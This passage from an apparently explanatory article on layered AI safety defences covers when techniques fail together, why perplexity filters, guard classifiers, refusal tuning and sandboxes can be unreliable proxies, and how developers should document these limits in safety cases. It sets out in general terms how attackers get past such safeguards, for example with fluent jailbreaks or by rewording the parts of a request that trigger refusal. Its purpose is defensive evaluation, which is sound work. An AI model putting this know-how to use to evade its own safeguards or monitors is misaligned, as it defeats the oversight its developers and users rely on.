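| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
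| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

(Dung and Mai's own summary table is kinder to Scientist AI and iterated amplification than their discussion is. The entries here follow the discussion.)

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all of their failure conditions. They are also the easiest to add to current training methods, so a developer who chooses techniques for ease may get little extra protection from combining them. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition. Dung and Mai consider that pair promising, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

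The table can't give the probability that two techniques will fail together. Both may be vulnerable to a condition without both failing when it occurs, and one likely condition could matter more than several unlikely ones. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it is most useful for choosing which combinations of techniques to test.

They also recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from existing defences over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. Suppose an existing defence misses 10 of 100 attacks. If a new technique misses only five, but all five are among those ten, five attacks still get through when both are used. Only two would get through if the new technique missed ten attacks but shared just two of those misses with the existing defence.

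### When a proxy is dependable

A proxy can be dependable if the system's design enforces its link to the target property. For example, a program can't get out of a sandbox through the network if every route out passes through a gate that denies all connections.

A proxy can also be dependable if attackers can't break its link to the unstated property without ruining the attack. An airport metal detector uses metal as a proxy for danger. It is dependable for guns, which are very hard to make without metal, but not for knives, which are easy to make from ceramic.

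Perplexity filters fail on both counts. Nothing in their design ensures that harmful requests are improbable text, and attackers can write fluent prompts that work. The filters seemed more dependable than they were because the optimisers of 2023 were weak.

Whether an accidental defence in a guard model or probe is worth keeping depends on what the classifier responds to. An attacker can add an apology to a harmful response without making it less useful. But replacing the names of chemicals with those of food flavourings can make the answers less accurate, and this drawback gives some protection to a classifier that examines prompt and response together.

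Refusal tuning cannot guarantee that a model will refuse, because it only changes the probabilities of different responses. If refusal depends on alarming words or on how the reply begins, attackers can change those and keep the harmful request. Training that ties refusal to the requested act is more dependable, because attackers cannot remove the act without giving up the request.

A sandbox can meet the first standard if someone checks its boundary, but not if it holds only because the model is too weak to escape.

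### What a developer should state

A developer can keep a technique that fails both tests, but has to be careful about what it claims in a safety case. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this term for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. For each technique that the argument relies on, the developer should state which property it depends on, the conditions tested, and what would withdraw the claim. An entry for a perplexity filter might contain the following:

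- Dependence: the filter blocks prompts that contain a run of improbable tokens. It does not detect harm.
- Conditions tested: English prompts with 20-token GCG strings. Fluent jailbreaks pass.
- Withdrawal: the claim lapses if the filter catches fewer than 17 of 20 newly generated strings in a weekly test, or if reviewers find that most successful attacks are fluent.

The developer can also run the filter but leave it out of the argument for safety. If that argument holds without the filter, a failure of the filter can't undermine it, but the developer still has to justify the filter's false alarms.

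Existing guidance covers much of this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that a proxy task is valid. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, which attackers they have considered and what they assume. It also recommends regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at release.

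The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks companies that sign the code to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update its report. Companies must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. A thorough account of a detector's limitations would name the feature it depends on, though the code doesn't specifically require this.

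*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets a stricter standard, based on "defeaters", which are possible reasons to doubt a claim. The claim and every claim that rests on it count as unsupported until the developer has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. "This filter may respond only to improbable wording" is a defeater for the claim that the filter detects harmful requests. Pratap and colleagues' fluent jailbreaks would confirm it, and the developer would then have to change the claim or the system.

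One objection is that this takes too much work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges that safety teams are short of time and resources, and proposes ranking defeaters so that teams address the most important first. A developer could start with any layer whose failure alone would let an attacker cause serious harm, and spend little time on a filter that the safety case doesn't rely on.

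More documentation may not produce more understanding, either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that people who work under time pressure or generate documents with AI can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. One such test for a filter would be to predict, before running the filter, how it will treat a fluent harmful request. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios but have not yet checked whether such tests measure understanding, and the tests would add to the workload.

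Publicly disclosing what a filter depends on can also help attackers, because they learn what to avoid. AISI suggests giving the justification to relevant outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. Keeping the dependence secret gains little time if attackers simply copy whatever gets through.
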